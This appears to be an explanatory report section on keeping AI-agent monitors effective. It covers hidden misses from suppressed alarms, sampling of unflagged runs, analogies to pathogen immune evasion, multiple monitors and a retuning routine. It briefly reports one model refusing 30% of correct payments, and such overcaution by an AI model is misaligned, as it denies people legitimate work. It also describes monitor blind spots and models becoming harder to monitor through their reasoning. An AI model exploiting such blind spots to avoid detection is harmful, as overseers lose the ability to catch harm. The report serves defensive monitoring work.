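Reviewers normally read only what the monitor flags, so they don't see the threats it misses. An operator who suppresses annoying alarms can therefore cause the monitor to miss more threats and notice only that there are fewer false alarms.

Suppose one rule produces 500 of the monitor's 1,000 daily false alarms and 20 of its 80 correct flags. If the operator switches the rule off, reviewers read 560 flags a day instead of 1,080, and precision rises from 7.4% to 10.7%. Recall falls from 80% to 60%, but nobody sees the 20 extra misses. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the change does 40 times as much harm as it prevents. Retraining on reviewed flags won't correct the mistake, because those 20 actions no longer reach a reviewer.

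Intezer's figures suggest that this can happen in practice. Its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically but judged only 79.8% to be benign. At least 1.9% of them, or about 1,400 alerts, were therefore closed with neither a benign verdict nor an analyst's review. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents across Intezer's customers began as alerts labeled low severity, which most security teams never investigate. Intezer has an interest in this finding because it sells a service that investigates every alert. That service still can't find harm that triggers no alert.

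#### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 1,000 and find no harm, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the harmful share of unflagged runs.

That 0.3% bound still allows low recall. If agents complete 100,000 runs a day, the monitor could miss about 300 harmful runs a day. If it correctly flags 80 a day, its recall could be as low as 21% (80 out of 380). To show that recall is at least 80%, the operator would have to rule out more than 20 misses a day, which means reviewing about 15,000 runs without finding a miss. Reviewers could do this in a month by reading 500 runs a day, provided that nothing important changed in that time.

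The bound also holds only if reviewers notice all the harm in the runs they read. If they miss a third of it, as the average player did in the browser game, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. Mixing planted cases into the sample would help measure how much reviewers miss.

Finding one harmful run among 1,000 is more informative. It suggests about 100 misses a day, although the 95% interval is wide, from about 3 to 560. The run itself may be more useful than the estimate, because it shows the operator a kind of harm that the monitor misses and can serve as a model for new planted cases.

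Reviewers can find more misses by reading extra runs that scored just below the threshold. The operator then has to give those runs less weight when estimating the overall miss rate. Part of the sample should still come from all unflagged runs, because a new kind of harm may score very low.

### How pathogens exploit tolerance

Coding agents set off old rules by accident, but pathogens evolve under pressure from the immune system. In molecular mimicry, part of a pathogen resembles one of the host's own molecules. Immune tolerance can then protect the pathogen, because the thymus has removed many of the T cells that would have recognized that part. The autoimmune disease APS1 shows the opposite problem: T cells attack the body's own molecules because the thymus failed to display them.

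Maguire, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular Mimicry as a Mechanism of Viral Immune Evasion and Autoimmunity*, compared short protein fragments from 134 viruses that infect humans with fragments of human proteins. Proteins from viruses whose infections last more than 21 days on average resembled human proteins more than those from viruses with shorter infections did. Herpesvirus and poxvirus proteins had more close matches than scrambled versions of the same proteins did, so the resemblance was probably not due to chance alone. A disproportionate share of the matches were with proteins that cells in the thymus make, as one would expect if mimicry helps viruses avoid T cells.

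This is indirect evidence, because the comparison doesn't show that the resemblance helped any virus survive. The evidence that mimicry can cause autoimmune disease is stronger. Sorci and colleagues cite experiments in which mice infected with herpes developed an immune attack on the cornea, unless researchers had removed or altered the viral protein that resembles a corneal one.

According to the review *Viral subversion of B-cell tolerance*, some persistent viruses carry surface sugars that are often structurally indistinguishable from the host's. Antibodies against those sugars may also attack the body, so a more aggressive immune system wouldn't solve the problem. Similarly, a monitor facing attacks that look like normal activity needs other evidence, such as what an action does or whether the user agreed to it.

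Other pathogens exploit the restraints on an immune response. Sorci and colleagues describe cytomegaloviruses that carry their own version of the calming signal IL-10 or prompt the host to make more of it. The parasite *Leishmania major* activates regulatory T cells, much as some tumours attract them.

A monitoring system's restraints include its suppressed alarms, exceptions for trusted programs and caps on how many runs it may stop. Each was probably reasonable when someone added it, but work and threats change. An operator can give every exception an expiry date and an owner who must justify renewing it. Random samples should include activity the exceptions cover, since that activity produces no flags for reviewers to check.

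### How varied MHC genes limit evasion

MHC molecules display pieces of protein to T cells, and the genes for them vary greatly between people. One explanation is that pathogens adapt to the common variants, which gives people with rare variants an advantage. *Role of MHC-Linked Susceptibility Genes*, a review of lupus genetics, also gives the explanation that someone with two different variants of an MHC gene can recognise a wider range of pathogens than someone with two copies of the same one.

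Experiments support the idea that adapting to one host involves a tradeoff. *Deep Sequencing of MHC-Adapted Viral Lines Reveals Complex Recombinational Exchanges* describes studies in which researchers passed a pathogen through a series of hosts. The pathogen generally became fitter in those hosts and less fit in hosts with different genes.

Before an MHC molecule can display a piece of HIV, the cell has to cut up the viral protein and move the pieces into position. Those two steps vary little between people, so a virus that evolved to avoid them should be harder to detect in everyone. *The Specificity and Polymorphism of the MHC Class I* (Schmid, Keşmir and de Boer, 2008) used software to predict which pieces would survive each step. Within a patient, HIV often acquired mutations that prevented particular pieces from forming, but the predicted number of usable pieces in the virus stayed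 roughly constant over 30 years.

Their explanation is that each MHC variant displays only a small share of the available pieces, so a mutation that hides one piece helps the virus only in people whose MHC molecules would have displayed that piece. Schmid and colleagues estimate that 39–66% of these mutations lose their advantage when the virus infects someone new. They predict that the pieces displayed by an average MHC variant cover about 17% of HIV's proteins, while those displayed by 32 variants together cover 94%.

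#### Whether varied monitors are worth the cost

The obvious way to copy this is to run several different monitors on every action and block the action if any monitor flags it. Suppose three monitors each have auto mode's measured rates of 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses, and 100 of every million actions are harmful. If their false alarms are independent, the three monitors together produce about 12,000 false alarms per million actions, instead of 4,000 for one monitor. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra 8,000 false alarms are as bad as 8 misses. Running all three is therefore better than running one only if together they miss fewer than about 9 of the 100 harmful actions, compared with 17 for one monitor.

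If three monitors missed threats independently, together they would easily achieve that, missing fewer than 1 in 100. But models make many of the same errors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found no measurable gain from mixing model families when 24 models looked for sabotaged code.

Each person carries only a few MHC variants, however, and different people carry different ones. The closer equivalent is for different teams or companies to use different monitors, with one monitor checking each action. If the monitors are equally accurate, this leaves the average rates of false alarms and misses unchanged, but makes one blind spot less likely to affect every team at once. A team whose monitor catches a new kind of harm can also warn the others, whereas unprotected hosts can't learn from someone else's T cells.

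The variety adds upkeep. Each monitor needs its own threshold and tests because models react differently to the same evidence. In one of Zanolini's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 30% of correct payments whose records appeared to show tampering, while three other models refused none. A company with little time for upkeep should probably maintain one monitor properly before adding a second, which should ideally read different evidence.

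### A retuning routine

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A monitor calibrated on an older agent may therefore miss more harm from a newer one, even if its threshold and false-alarm rate stay the same. It would then raise fewer correct flags, which could look like a drop in harm. Whenever the agent's model changes, the operator should treat the old miss rate as out of date and repeat the planted tests with the new agent, both with and without its written reasoning.

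A routine for this and other changes could run as follows:

1. **Watch for triggers.** These include a new agent or monitor model, a new tool, a missed planted case, harm in the random sample and an unusual number of flags. If flags are independent and average 1,080 a day, chance alone will move the count by more than about 100 roughly once a year. Real flags cluster, so the operator should base the limit on past counts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a formal test that looks for a harmful rise in a model's errors while limiting false alarms.
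2. **Stop automatic changes and find the cause.** *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating a detected shift as a reason to reassess. An organisation can suspend automatic updates and collect a new representative sample for review. Reviewers can then work out whether harmless work, harmful behaviour or the base rate has changed.
3. **Test the repair before release.** The revised monitor should face old and recent planted cases, along with fresh harmless runs from each kind of task. It can then score live work without blocking anything while the old monitor stays in charge. To compare their errors, reviewers need to read only the runs on which the two disagree. If that is 300 of 100,000 runs, the comparison is quite cheap.
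4. **Release it gradually and keep a way back.** The operator can start with 5% of runs and decide beforehand what would reverse the release, such as twice as many false alarms or a fall in recall on planted cases. Each version should include the model, instructions, threshold and exceptions, so that the operator can restore all of them together.

Restoring the old monitor helps only if the revision caused the problem. If a new agent has made both versions of the monitor unreliable, the operator can return to the previous agent or limit the new one to reversible actions until a monitor passes the tests.
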